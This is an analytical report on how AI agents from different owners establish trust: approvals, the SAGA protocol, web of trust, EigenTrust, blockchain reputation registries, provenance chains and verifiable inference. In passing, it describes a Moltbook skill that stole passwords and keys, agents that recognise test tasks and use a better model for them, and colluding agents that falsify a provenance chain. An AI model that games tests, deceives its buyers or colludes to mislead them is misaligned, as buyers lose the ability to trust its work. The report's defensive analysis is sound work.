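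A directory can tie its approval to the hash of the files it reviewed, so that any change to them requires a new decision. That doesn't cover code the skill downloads later, or a model that runs on the publisher's own servers. According to Microsoft's deployment guidance, its Microsoft 365 office software has a separate approval step for updates to agents. This gives administrators a chance to notice a change, but it also gives them more requests to read.

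An agent's permissions can also grow while the agent stays the same. In Entra, an administrator can let agents inherit "all allowed" permissions for a particular service from their blueprint. If someone later grants the blueprint a new permission for that service, the agents receive it without a further prompt. Microsoft recommends starting with an explicit list of essential permissions instead. The list can still cover up to 10 services with up to 40 permissions each, so it protects the company only if someone keeps it short.

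### What a stranger can learn from an approval

Suppose the sensor supplier tells the purchasing agent that the supplier's own administrator has approved its agent. The manufacturer can't see what the administrator examined, which version of the agent it was, or how long the examination took. Even a careful administrator would mainly have checked whether the agent was safe for the supplier. A dishonest supplier can also approve its own agent, just as it could certify that agent under ATI.

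When a publisher offers an Entra blueprint to several companies, each company must approve it separately. Entra doesn't notify the publisher when a customer approves it, and one customer's approval grants the agent no access at another. Requiring separate approvals is sensible because a permission that is harmless at one company may expose medical records at another.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents under one organisation's control, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. They argue that governance that is sufficient within one organisation is not sufficient in the other settings, because the necessary controls are beyond that organisation's reach. Kroehl likewise describes Entra as a system for a single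 enterprise. For an approval to be useful to outsiders, the approver would have to state at least which version they examined, for which use, by what method and when the approval expires, and outsiders would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### SAGA: one provider between many owners

SAGA extends central approval to agents with different owners. In the design that Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, proposed, a central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and their agents. Each user writes a contact policy that specifies which other agents may contact theirs, and how often. For the sensor purchase, it would work like this:

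1. The manufacturer and the supplier each register a responsible person with the Provider, which uses an outside service to verify that person's identity. They then register their agents. The supplier also uploads its contact policy and a batch of one-time keys.
2. The purchasing agent asks the Provider for access to the supplier agent. The Provider finds the most specific rule that matches the purchasing agent and checks how many keys it may still have. If any remain, the Provider sends it the supplier agent's address and one key.
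3. Each agent combines a private key of its own with a public key of the other's, and both arrive at the same secret number.
4. The supplier agent uses this secret to encrypt an access token for the purchasing agent. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
5. The two agents now communicate directly, and the purchasing agent attaches the token to every request.

If the policy allows ten keys and each token allows 50 requests, the purchasing agent can make 500 requests before the supplier has to renew its allowance. Someone who hijacked the agent would have the same limit. Allowing fewer requests per token reduces the possible damage, but the agent then has to contact the Provider more often. In tests with the agents and the Provider on three continents, the scheme added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes.

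However, SAGA enforces the policy of the agent that receives a request, so when the purchasing agent contacts the supplier, the rules protect only the supplier. The manufacturer learns which registered person is responsible for the supplier agent, which helps if it has to sue, but it learns nothing about the sensors. Both companies must also use the same Provider, because Syros and colleagues leave cooperation between Providers to future work.

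The 2025 paper gave an informal argument for SAGA's security. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) then modelled the protocol in ProVerif and Verifpal, two programs for analysing cryptographic protocols, and proved that agent registration and communication between agents are authentic and that the content of the communication stays secret. The proofs hold against an attacker who can intercept any message and invent new ones but can't break the cryptography. They don't cover an authorised agent that lies, and Syros and colleagues explicitly exclude defence against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions from an attacker.

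The design also assumes that the Provider follows the protocol. The Provider may try to learn who contacts whom, but it is trusted to check identities, apply the contact policies and keep its registers safe. Laws and colleagues, two of whom helped design SAGA, examined what happens if it doesn't do this. A compromised Provider could admit users without linking them to a real person, expose private data, allow forbidden contacts and block permitted ones. They proposed three ways to guard against this and measured how many of the most common requests each could handle compared with the original design.

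| Safeguard | How it works | Requests handled, compared with SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Several copies of the Provider must agree on every operation | About 1% |
| Monitoring | The system's operator or its cloud company examines the Provider's logs | About 95% |
| Auditing | Agents' owners send test requests and check the answers | About 85% |

Replication can prevent a false decision, while monitoring and auditing can only detect one and don't cover every kind of attack. But a Provider that handled 100,000 requests a minute would manage only about 1,000 with full replication. Laws and colleagues therefore also suggest a hybrid that reserves replication for the most sensitive agents and uses less demanding checks for the rest.

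Replication works only if an attacker controls no more than a limited share of the copies. If the Provider's administrator can log in to all of them, that one person can still decide which agents to admit. The copies would need separate operators, and the agents' owners would have to agree on the operators.

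## Endorsements and ratings by peers

Even if separate operators ran the copies of SAGA's Provider, the copies would still decide together which agents to admit. The manufacturer could instead ask companies it already deals with whether they know the sensor supplier, and those companies could ask others. Peer systems record these recommendations as signed statements or ratings, and software combines them into a result. The manufacturer then has to judge the recommenders as well as the supplier.

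### PGP: signatures between acquaintances

Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991 and soon added a "web of trust", in which users sign each other's public keys instead of relying on a certificate authority. For example, Anna might meet Ben, check his passport and compare the fingerprint of his key with that of the copy on her computer. If they match, she signs the key to tell others that, as far as she knows, it belongs to Ben.

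The software records separately whether Anna's key is really hers and whether she is careful when she signs other people's keys. Each user privately sets how far they trust her to be careful, as full, marginal or none. By default GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP, accepts a stranger's key if one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people have signed it, and if the path from the user to the stranger has no more than five steps. A manufacturer that fully trusts Anna would therefore accept Ben's key, which she has signed. It would not accept the keys that Ben has signed unless it also trusted him to sign carefully.

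The web of trust stayed small. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz et al., 2011) examined about 2.7 million keys from public servers. The largest group in which every key could be reached from every other through signatures had only about 45,000 keys. Signing someone's key takes a meeting and some care, and the signer gains little from it. The software was also hard to use. In Whitten and Tygar's *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), only four of the twelve test users correctly signed and encrypted an email within 90 minutes.

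The key servers' openness also caused problems, because they let anyone attach a signature to anyone's key and never deleted one. In 2019, somebody added so many worthless signatures to the keys of two well-known PGP contributors that GnuPG had trouble loading them. GnuPG's developers responded by making the program ignore other people's signatures on keys from the servers by default, which removed the easiest way to find a chain of signatures leading to a stranger's key.

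### EigenTrust: the rater's score counts

Someone who signs a PGP key vouches for the owner's name, but the manufacturer also wants to know how the supplier treats its customers. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina addressed this problem in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003) for file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers and some of the files were fakes. In EigenTrust, a rating counts for more if the rater has a high score. Each score therefore depends on other scores, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until they settle.

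Each peer j first subtracts its bad experiences with peer i from its good ones and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides by its total for all peers. The result, cⱼᵢ, is the share of j's trust that goes to i. Because the shares add up to 1, j gains no influence by handing out more ratings. In each round, peer i gets a new score:

new tᵢ = (1 − a) × (c₁ᵢt₁ + c₂ᵢt₂ + … + cₙᵢtₙ) + a × pᵢ

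Here tⱼ is peer j's current score and n is the number of peers. Some peers are trusted from the start, and pᵢ is peer i's share of this initial trust. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the total returns to the pre-trusted peers in each round.

In a network of three peers, A gives all its trust to B. B gives 0.9 of its trust to A and 0.1 to C, which has done a few jobs well. C is a cheat with several accounts that praise only one another, so the calculation can treat them as one peer that gives all its trust to itself. Each peer starts with a score of one third. If A is pre-trusted and a is 0.2, A's score after one round is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.2, or 0.44.

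| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, nobody pre-trusted | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Many rounds, nobody pre-trusted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Many rounds, A pre-trusted | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Many rounds, C pre-trusted by mistake | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If no peer is pre-trusted, B passes a little trust to C in every round and C passes none back, so C ends up with all of it. Returning a fifth of the total to A each round limits C's score to 0.15. That score depends on how much trust B gives C, not on how many accounts C runs, and it would fall to zero if B gave C none. The scores only rank the peers, so 0.15 does not mean a 15% chance that C is honest.

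The table also shows how much depends on the choice of pre-trusted peers. Kamvar and colleagues suggested choosing a network's designers and first members, who have little reason to harm it. That is sensible for a file-sharing network, but in a market where agents belong to strangers, whoever picks these peers has much the same power as a browser maker deciding which certificate authorities to include in its root store.

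### Why one party can pose as many

C's extra accounts are a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that such an attack is practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. A computer on a network receives only messages, so to decide whether a new identity belongs to a separate party, it can either test that identity directly or rely on identities it has already accepted.

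A test could require every identity to solve a hard puzzle at the same time, which limits how many identities one machine can support. But an attacker whose equipment matches 1,000 of the weakest honest machines can still pass as 1,000 parties. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each and pass as any number. Fake identities can also vouch for each other. If three accepted identities are enough to introduce a new one, an attacker who gets three fakes accepted can introduce as many more as it likes. To prevent this, all participants would need roughly equal resources and would have to be tested simultaneously, which Douceur considered unrealistic for a large network.

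PGP and EigenTrust are consistent with this argument, because anyone can still create a thousand PGP keys. These systems can limit how much trust flows from real participants to fake ones, but only as long as the real participants don't endorse the wrong party.

### NostrAgent: ten paths through one mistake

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, apply the idea to AI agents. Their prototype uses Nostr, a network of relay servers that store and forward signed messages. One agent can publish a statement that another has a certain capability, such as weather forecasting, with a confidence between 0 and 1. An agent's operator chooses a few starting points it trusts, and the software looks for paths of endorsements from there to the stranger, up to four links long. It combines the paths as follows:

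trust = 1 − ∏ (1 − d^length × product of the weights)

The weights are the confidences along a path, and every link multiplies the path's value by d, normally 0.5. The software treats the result for one path as the chance that the path gives good support. The symbol ∏ means that the software multiplies together the chances of failure for all paths. Trust is then the chance that at least one path gives good support.

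Suppose the manufacturer endorses a distributor with a confidence of 0.9. The distributor fully endorses an inspection firm, which fully endorses the sensor supplier. This three-link path gives 0.5³ × 0.9 × 1 × 1, or about 0.11, which is suitably low for such an indirect endorsement.

Now suppose that the manufacturer has misjudged the distributor, which has invented ten inspection firms that all endorse the supplier. Ten paths give 1 − (1 − 0.1125)¹⁰, or about 0.70, and twenty give 0.91. The formula treats the paths as separate evidence, although they all depend on one judgement of the distributor. Counting that shared link only once would give 0.45 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰), or about 0.42, and the result could never exceed 0.45, however many firms the distributor invented.

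Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that shared links always raise the score. They reply that for two paths of two links each that share one link, the error is at most 1/16. This is correct. With full confidence everywhere, the formula gives 0.44 instead of the correct 0.38. But the bound covers only such pairs, and in the example with ten longer paths the error is 0.27, more than four times as large. They have not measured the error in a real network.

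Larsen and Moghaddam's main defence against fakes is to charge for identities. In their tests, a ring of 20 fake agents reached a trust score of 0.998 when identities were free. With a fee of 1,000 satoshis per identity (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin), that ring costs 20,000 satoshis, and five fakes reach 0.48 for 5,000. At 100,000 dollars per bitcoin, those fees come to only 20 and 5 dollars, so they call the scheme a deterrent rather than real resistance. It could discourage the theft of a few cents' worth of weather data, but probably not an attacker who is after a 5,000-dollar order.

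NostrAgent allows only positive endorsements, so that rivals can't use negative ones to attack each other. A cheated customer can withdraw its endorsement, but if it never gave one, it has no way to warn others. Withdrawals may not reach everyone, because the relays don't synchronise and somebody could send different records to different relays. The search for paths also becomes slow in dense networks. It took 3 milliseconds among 100 agents and 2.4 seconds among 500, the largest network tested.

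### ERC-8004: open ratings on three blockchains

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard, has far more agents and hardly any restrictions on who may rate them. Its identity registry gives each agent a transferable token and records where to find the agent's description file. In the reputation registry, any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators can submit a number and attach two freely chosen labels.

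Besides the registrations described at the start, 173,473 in all, Xiong and colleagues collected about 155,000 ratings from the same three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
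| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The second row may even be an overestimate. Xiong and colleagues call the service addresses live in their summary, but their classification counts any address that a valid file declares. Many registrations are little more than reserved names. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a description file, and owners registered almost half of all agents in batches. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents have a valid file, but many of these files are copies: 49,187 agents, almost all on that chain, share one stock description of a trading agent.

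Mass registration can be innocent. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, as a service that signs up its users might do. But a buyer browsing the registry still has to sort through all the empty entries.

The ratings are hard to compare because the standard sets no common scale. Under the label "reachable", some reviewers enter 1 for yes and others enter a score up to 100. Under "review", some use a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale. On Base, 730 ratings record an agent's revenue, often in the thousands. An average of an agent's ratings could therefore combine a yes, a mark out of five and a sum of money. Xiong and colleagues note that the designers deliberately left the rating field open so that developers could record different things.

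### What one rating does to an average

The registry's own summary function returns the mean of the ratings a reader selects. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, their sum is nm. One more rating x changes the mean to (nm + x)/(n + 1). To move the mean to any target τ, a reviewer only has to solve for x:

x = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single new rating of about −155,000 (1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9) would bring that mean down to zero, and the registry would accept it because it allows numbers of up to 39 digits. A single rating can also raise a mean. An agent with ten ratings and a mean of 40 needs one rating of 645 to reach 95.

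Capping ratings at 100 blocks this trick, but a cheat can submit several ratings of 100 instead. With k of them, the new mean is (nm + 100k)/(n + k), which reaches the target when k is at least n(τ − m)/(100 − τ). An agent with ten ratings and a mean of 80 would need ten perfect ratings to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer ratings, and among ratings that appear to use a hundred-point scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed just one perfect rating to reach 90. The median cost is therefore that of one rating, between $0.0027 and $0.055.

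A median, the middle value when all ratings are in order, is much less sensitive to outliers. One extreme rating moves it at most to a neighbouring value, and an attacker needs about half of all ratings to control it. But agents on Ethereum had only two ratings on average, so three fakes would outnumber them. The table applies the three methods to the agent with 1,552 ratings, assuming that all those ratings were close to 100 and that each fake costs the median price on Base.

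| How a reader combines the ratings | Fakes needed to push the result below 50 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, any number allowed | 1 | $0.003 |
| Mean, ratings limited to 0–100 | 1,549 | $4.18 |
| Median | 1,553 | $4.19 |

Better statistics therefore raise the attacker's cost from a fraction of a cent to about four dollars. Limiting each reviewer to one rating per agent would help a little more, since one account on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. The attacker would then need a new account for each fake rating, but these are easy to get if accounts are free.

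These attacks are cheap, but so far there has also been little to gain from them. On Base, the agents to which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments had received a median total of 70 cents through x402, a protocol for automatic payments between programs. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but still a small amount. The study did not look for buyers who had lost money. An attacker would have a much stronger incentive to buy a reputation if it could help win a 5,000-dollar order.

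### Who paid for the reviewers' accounts

A new blockchain account needs some of the chain's currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues looked up which account had first funded each reviewer, then which had funded that account, and so on. They flagged reviewers as coordinated if their funding led back to a common source. The flagged reviewers are the 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% in the table.

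The test could also flag unrelated people. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange often get their first funds from the same exchange account. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, but they don't describe excluding exchanges. A platform that gives every new user a few cents for fees would also look like the organizer of a fraud. The percentages are therefore better evidence of shared funding than of fraud.

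For some groups, the reviewers' behaviour adds strong evidence that they aren't independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 of the chain's 29,444 ratings, and 73% of those were exactly 70. On Base, somebody used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction. The funding test leaves out accounts funded by contracts, so it could have missed the group on Base. This means the test can miss groups as well as raise false alarms.

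Other results are harder to interpret. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers raised agents' scores by a median of 11 points where other ratings existed for comparison, but on BNB Smart Chain they lowered scores by a median of 9 points. Someone trying to promote agents would not lower their scores, although someone trying to harm rivals might. Some of these reviewers may be automatic services that work through the registry and publish a score for every agent.

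Payment evidence doesn't settle whether the flagged ratings are genuine either. On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and 92.6% of them were from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without one. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the claim is worthless because the registry doesn't verify it. Yet 669 of the 770 ratings cite an x402 payment that exists on the blockchain, and all but one of these payments went to the escrow account of a single marketplace. At least 612 ratings by flagged reviewers therefore refer to real payments. Either a ring paid itself to look genuine, or the test flagged real customers of a marketplace that had also supplied their first funds.

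A missing proof also doesn't show that the reviewer was never a customer, since a customer might have used a free service or paid in some other way. Xiong and colleagues also checked how many reviewers on Base had ever made a payment of the type x402 uses, to anyone, and found that only 6.2% had. Even if the funding test is wrong about many reviewers, the purchasing agent has almost no evidence that a given rating came from a customer.

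### The intended defences, and the registry since May

The standard's designers did not intend buyers to rely on the plain average. They require anyone who requests a summary to list the reviewers to include, and they warn that accepting ratings from anyone invites Sybil attacks. Buyers can also select a single label. For anything more complicated, the designers expected other companies to compute scores and rate the reviewers.

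Selecting reviewers is the strongest of these defences, because it brings back the web of trust. A thousand fake accounts are harmless to a buyer that counts only the ratings of its ten regular trading partners. But those partners may never have dealt with the supplier. Reviewers on Base rated 9.3 agents each on average, so ten average reviewers would cover at most 93 of the 50,985 agents, or about one in 550. Selecting a label helps less, because reviewers use different scales under the same label. Helixa, an outside service, scores agents on Base from 0 to 100, but Xiong and colleagues point out that such services still rely on ratings that are easy to manipulate.

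Xiong and colleagues recommend that each label have a fixed scale, that summaries use a median or similar statistic, and that each rating refer to a payment the registry can verify. They would also count reviewers with the same funder as one and make influence more expensive as the money at stake grows. Counting by funder would discourage careless cheats, but a careful one could fund each account from a different source. It would also give all customers who fund their accounts from the same exchange a single vote.

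The registry has grown a great deal since May, and anyone can still register or rate at little cost. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains as of 1 September 2026 in *Web3 × AI Agents*. On BNB Smart Chain, the number of agents rose from about 90,000 to more than 324,000, but the number of ratings rose only from 29,444 to 29,626, so nearly all the new agents have no ratings. Ratings on Base grew to roughly 460,000. Across all the chains, 21,872 addresses wrote all the ratings, and a single address wrote all those on Gnosis.

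Shen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inflated registration. On BNB Smart Chain, a huge number of addresses registered about one agent each, which would fit people hoping for free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of more than 33 agents each. A limit per address would stop only the Avalanche pattern. Shen and colleagues argue that registration fees would not stop that pattern, but it is hard to see why if the owner must pay the fee for every agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity, with most of the useful evidence concentrated in a few agents.

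The blockchain does preserve evidence well. Every rating carries the signature of the account that submitted it, and stays on record even if the reviewer withdraws it. If the supplier cheats the manufacturer out of its money, the manufacturer can list every account that praised the supplier. But the list contains only account numbers, not names, and nobody is appointed to judge the reviewers. The manufacturer can ignore those accounts in future, but their owner can replace each one for less than a cent. In PGP's web of trust, by contrast, Anna would have to explain to people who know her why she vouched for Ben.

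### Isnad: naming everyone who passed it on

In early 2026, an AI agent called eudaemon_0 proposed that every skill agents install should show who wrote it, who audited it and who vouched for it. It was warning other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, after another agent scanned 286 skills in one directory and found that a supposed weather skill stole passwords and keys. It borrowed the idea from the isnad, the chain of named transmitters that Islamic scholars attach to a hadith, a report of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did.

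The account comes from BornAgainBeardy (2026) in *Moltbook Weekly*, a blog written by an AI agent that takes part in Moltbook, so it is weak evidence of how much support the idea had. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* also says a human may have steered some of eudaemon_0's activity. The replies are interesting whoever wrote them. Some agents wanted to start with a few trusted auditors, like EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. Others preferred ERC-8004, and one argued that 847 successful transactions without a dispute are better evidence than vouches from three agents.

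That argument depends on the transactions being with real customers, and fake ones can cost almost nothing. Shen and colleagues found that the median payment through one widely used x402 contract on Base was 0.0012 dollars. At that price, 847 payments cost about one dollar, and a cheat who trades with its own accounts gets the dollar back. They also found that on one day in December 2025, at least 42% of the money in the contract's records was the same dollars moving from one address to the next.

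*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) bases a design for systems in which AI agents pass information to one another on the isnad, the chain of transmitters behind a hadith. Hadith scholars assessed each transmitter's honesty and accuracy, and kept biographical records that they revised when errors came to light. They trusted a chain less if it had a gap, and never more than its weakest transmitter. Separate chains with the same report could support each other. Scholars also examined the report's content, because a report could be false even if its chain was flawless.

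In Raja's version, the transmitters are sources, people, programs and particular versions of AI models. Suppose the supplier agent tells the purchasing agent that a sensor works down to −40 °C. The chain might start with the maker's data sheet and go through a program that extracted the figure, a model that summarised it, and finally the supplier agent. If the extraction program has a record of dropping minus signs, its poor grade limits the grade of the whole chain. The system compares the claim with other knowledge, then passes it on, sends it to a human or blocks it.

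The weakest-link rule is easy to explain, and it shows which transmitter caused a rejection. But it can overrate long chains. If each of ten transmitters independently gets 90% of claims right, the weakest is still at 90%, while the chance that all ten were right is only 35%. NostrAgent's formula accounts for this better because it multiplies the weights. But Raja's rule for supporting chains is sounder, because it counts only independent chains. The ten invented inspection firms would add no extra support, since every path to them runs through the same distributor.

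Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. It blocked every claim with a rejected transmitter in its chain, which mainly confirms that the program follows its own rule. In a harder test, the system had to work out the grades of four transmitters from checks of their past claims, and it got three right. The fourth had the highest error rate, but it appeared too rarely in the sample for the system to grade it. A newly created supplier agent would pose the same problem. A planned comparison with a simpler method failed because the system never passed more than 4.8% of the claims.

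According to its documentation, ISNAD, the software that goes with the paper, grades the chain, not the truth of the claim. Raja also leaves out collusion between agents and the use of signatures to prove who passed on what. Signatures would be fairly easy to add and would stop the supplier from inserting into the chain a respected laboratory that never saw the sensor. Historians such as Joseph Schacht suspected that people had improved many hadith chains in this way. Collusion is harder to deal with. If the supplier and a well-graded distributor agree to change −10 °C to −40 °C, both can sign, and the purchasing agent receives a complete chain with good grades and the wrong temperature.

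## Checks that anyone can repeat

The manufacturer could expose the altered temperature with an hour's test in a laboratory freezer. If it buys one sample, cools it to −40 °C and finds that it stops working, the good grades of everyone who passed on the claim no longer matter. A stranger can repeat a measurement that is published with its method and readings, but can only decide whether to believe an endorsement, which is the signer's opinion.

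Most work that agents sell each other is digital. Suppose the manufacturer also hires an outside agent to extract the temperature ranges from suppliers' data sheets. There are five main ways to check such work.

| Method | What the checker needs | What the result shows | Cost | What the checker must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test task | A task with a known answer | Whether the agent got that task right | The price of the test jobs | That the agent treats real jobs the same way |
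| Re-running the work | The inputs, program and settings | Whether the same work gives the same result | About as much as the original work | That the inputs were true |
| Challenge period | A published result backed by a deposit | That nobody disproved the result in time | A delay, plus a re-run for anyone who checks | That somebody able to check did so |
| Cryptographic proof | The proof and a fingerprint of the model | That this model produced this output from this input | Roughly 40 to 95 times the original computing time | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
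| Secure hardware | A report signed by the chip | Which program was running | Little extra computing | The chip's maker, and that nobody has extracted the key |

### Test tasks, re-runs and challenges

The manufacturer could test the agent on data sheets whose temperature ranges the manufacturer already knows. A single test would reveal very little. In an illustration, Mittal assumes that good agents succeed 92% of the time and weak ones 55%, so a weak agent would pass one test more often than not. With 20 tests and a pass mark of 15, a good agent passes 99.6% of the time and a weak one 5.5%. Mittal estimates that testing adds at most one extra job for each new pairing of provider and task, which looks far too low at these rates. An agent that recognises a test can also use a better model for it, so the tests should look like ordinary work and continue after the agent is hired.

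A checker can re-run the work without knowing the right answer in advance. For an ordinary program this is simple, because the same input gives the same output and the checker only has to compare hashes. It is harder for language models because they calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. On most computers (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) in the last digit. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that the order varies with the software and with how many requests the server handles at once. The resulting differences can change a token (a word or part of a word), which can change everything after it. A method called TOPLOC therefore compares fingerprints of the model's intermediate values and tolerates small differences, which makes the check approximate.

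To re-run the work, the checker also needs the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes re-running large models locally as infeasible for customers, and many providers keep their models secret. But some results are much easier to check than to produce. To check a sorted list, the buyer only has to confirm that it is in order and contains the same items as the original.

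With a challenge period, nobody has to re-run the work unless they suspect something. The provider publishes its result and puts down a deposit, and anyone who gets a different result can dispute it before a deadline. The two sides then compare their intermediate results, halving the disputed stretch each time, until they find the first step where they differ. This takes about 30 comparisons for a billion steps. A referee then recomputes only that step. In the forum discussion of the standard that De Rossi and colleagues proposed, a developer describes a challenge period of 24 hours, extended to 48 when the network is congested. That delay hardly matters for a shipment of sensors, but it rules out this method for an agent that needs an answer in two seconds. The method also protects the buyer only if somebody with the model and the inputs checks the result in time.

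### What it costs to prove a model's answer

A cryptographic proof can show that a computation was done correctly without anyone having to watch it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation, is the simplest illustration. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, gives C. Recomputing C in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes 75 million. If C is wrong, the two results almost never match, provided that the provider fixed C before it knew r.

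Sable, Solberg's proof system, extends a related method to the whole model. The provider commits to the model's weights (its learned numbers) and to the intermediate values by publishing the root of a Merkle tree. A hash of everything published so far supplies the random numbers, so the provider can't choose them and nobody has to question the provider live. Anyone can check the proof later without having the weights.

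These proofs have become practical for large models very recently. In March, *NanoZK* (2026) measured proofs for complete blocks of only very small models and extrapolated to the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019. By November, Solberg could prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. At public rental prices, this cost 6.4 cents, or about 16 dollars per million tokens. Across the models tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proved. Longer texts took more time per token. Four separate texts of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds, but a single text of the same total length took 398.

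The 6.4-cent cost of a proof is negligible for a 5,000-dollar order, but the median x402 payment that Shen and colleagues found, 0.0012 dollars, would cover less than 2% of it. Checking a proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core, and the proofs are large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes.

The provider also has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, this version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, its scores on two common tests were within 1.7 points of the originals. More seriously, Sable's proofs aren't "zero-knowledge", meaning they reveal more than the truth of the claim. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

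FlashProve, which Anthropic released the same month, does hide the weights. One motive, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is that a routing service could substitute a cheaper model without the user being able to tell. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses only about 16 billion, and that a proof is about 18.8 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. By default each proof covers only one token, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as one for a shorter reply. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or almost 13 terabytes for a model with 400.7 billion weights.

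Secure hardware takes much less computation. The processor runs a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or change, computes a hash of the program, and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This closes the gap in ATI, where an attacker who controlled the caller's computer could send a false report about the model it was running. But the relying party depends on the chip maker much as a browser depends on a certificate authority, and an attacker who extracted one key could sign any number of false reports.

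Neither a proof nor a signed report shows that the answer is right. If a model misreads "−10 °C" as "−40 °C", the provider can still prove that the model gave that answer. The data sheet may also be false. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a manufacturer's agent that can't check a supplier's claims about its production, emissions and finances because the records are confidential. CCTI, a new research centre, wants to tie such data to its sources and let suppliers prove facts about it without disclosing it. For example, a meter could sign its readings and the supplier could use them to prove that its emissions were below a limit, though somebody would still have to check that the meter was measuring the right pipe.

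### Mittal's notary

A small buyer can't afford 20 tests for every agent it meets, so it makes sense for one tester to serve many buyers. That tester could become another certifier whose word everyone has to accept. Mittal argues that it should act as a notary rather than a judge. It would run a public test with a stated random seed, which fixes the selection of questions, and publish a signed transcript of the questions and answers. Anyone who doubted the result could run the test again.

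The transcripts would go into a public log. A notary could also post a bond. If a re-run showed that it had inflated a result, the bond would go to a buyer it had harmed. Buyers would compare each notary's results with their own experience and give less weight to notaries that were regularly too generous. A buyer who trusted no notary could still test agents itself, so a corrupt notary would make the market somewhat less efficient but wouldn't make it collapse.

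Mittal also works out when overclaiming stops paying. Let g be the gain from passing as a reliable agent, and c the cost of keeping up the pretence through tests and repeated dealings. Dishonest agents have no reason to overclaim if

c > g.

If an honest agent pays c_H for a credential worth g, and a pretender pays an additional c to fake it, faking is unprofitable only when c_H + c > g. Honest agents will seek the credential only if c_H is no more than g. For example, if a reputation for reliability is worth $1,000 and the test costs an honest agent $100, faking must cost more than an additional $900 to be unprofitable.

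Reputation can supply part of this cost. Mittal estimates that an agent with a probability p of being discovered in each period stands to lose about δ/(1 − δ) × p × g, where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, that is 0.9g, so the tests need to add only slightly more than 0.1g. This works only if the agent can't return under a new name. And g grows with the money at stake, so a credential that costs 900 dollars to fake gives little protection on a 5,000-dollar order.

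Mittal's simulation behaves as the formula predicts. Without tests, almost all providers stop investing in quality. When the cost of overclaiming is 1.5 times the gain, 58% of providers invest. But Mittal set each provider's reliability by hand and used no language model, so the simulation only illustrates the theory.

Mittal admits that a provider and a notary can profit from collusion until buyers notice, that re-runs cost money, and that subtle bias in the choice of tests won't show up in a log. The last problem is easy to underestimate. A weak agent has a 5.5% chance of passing the 20-question test described above. If a friendly notary runs the test with 50 different seeds, the chance of at least one pass is about 94%, and the notary can publish only the transcript of a pass. That transcript is accurate, and anyone who repeats the test with the same seed may well get the same result.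 The buyer could prevent this by supplying the seed, or the notary could register each test in the log before running it.

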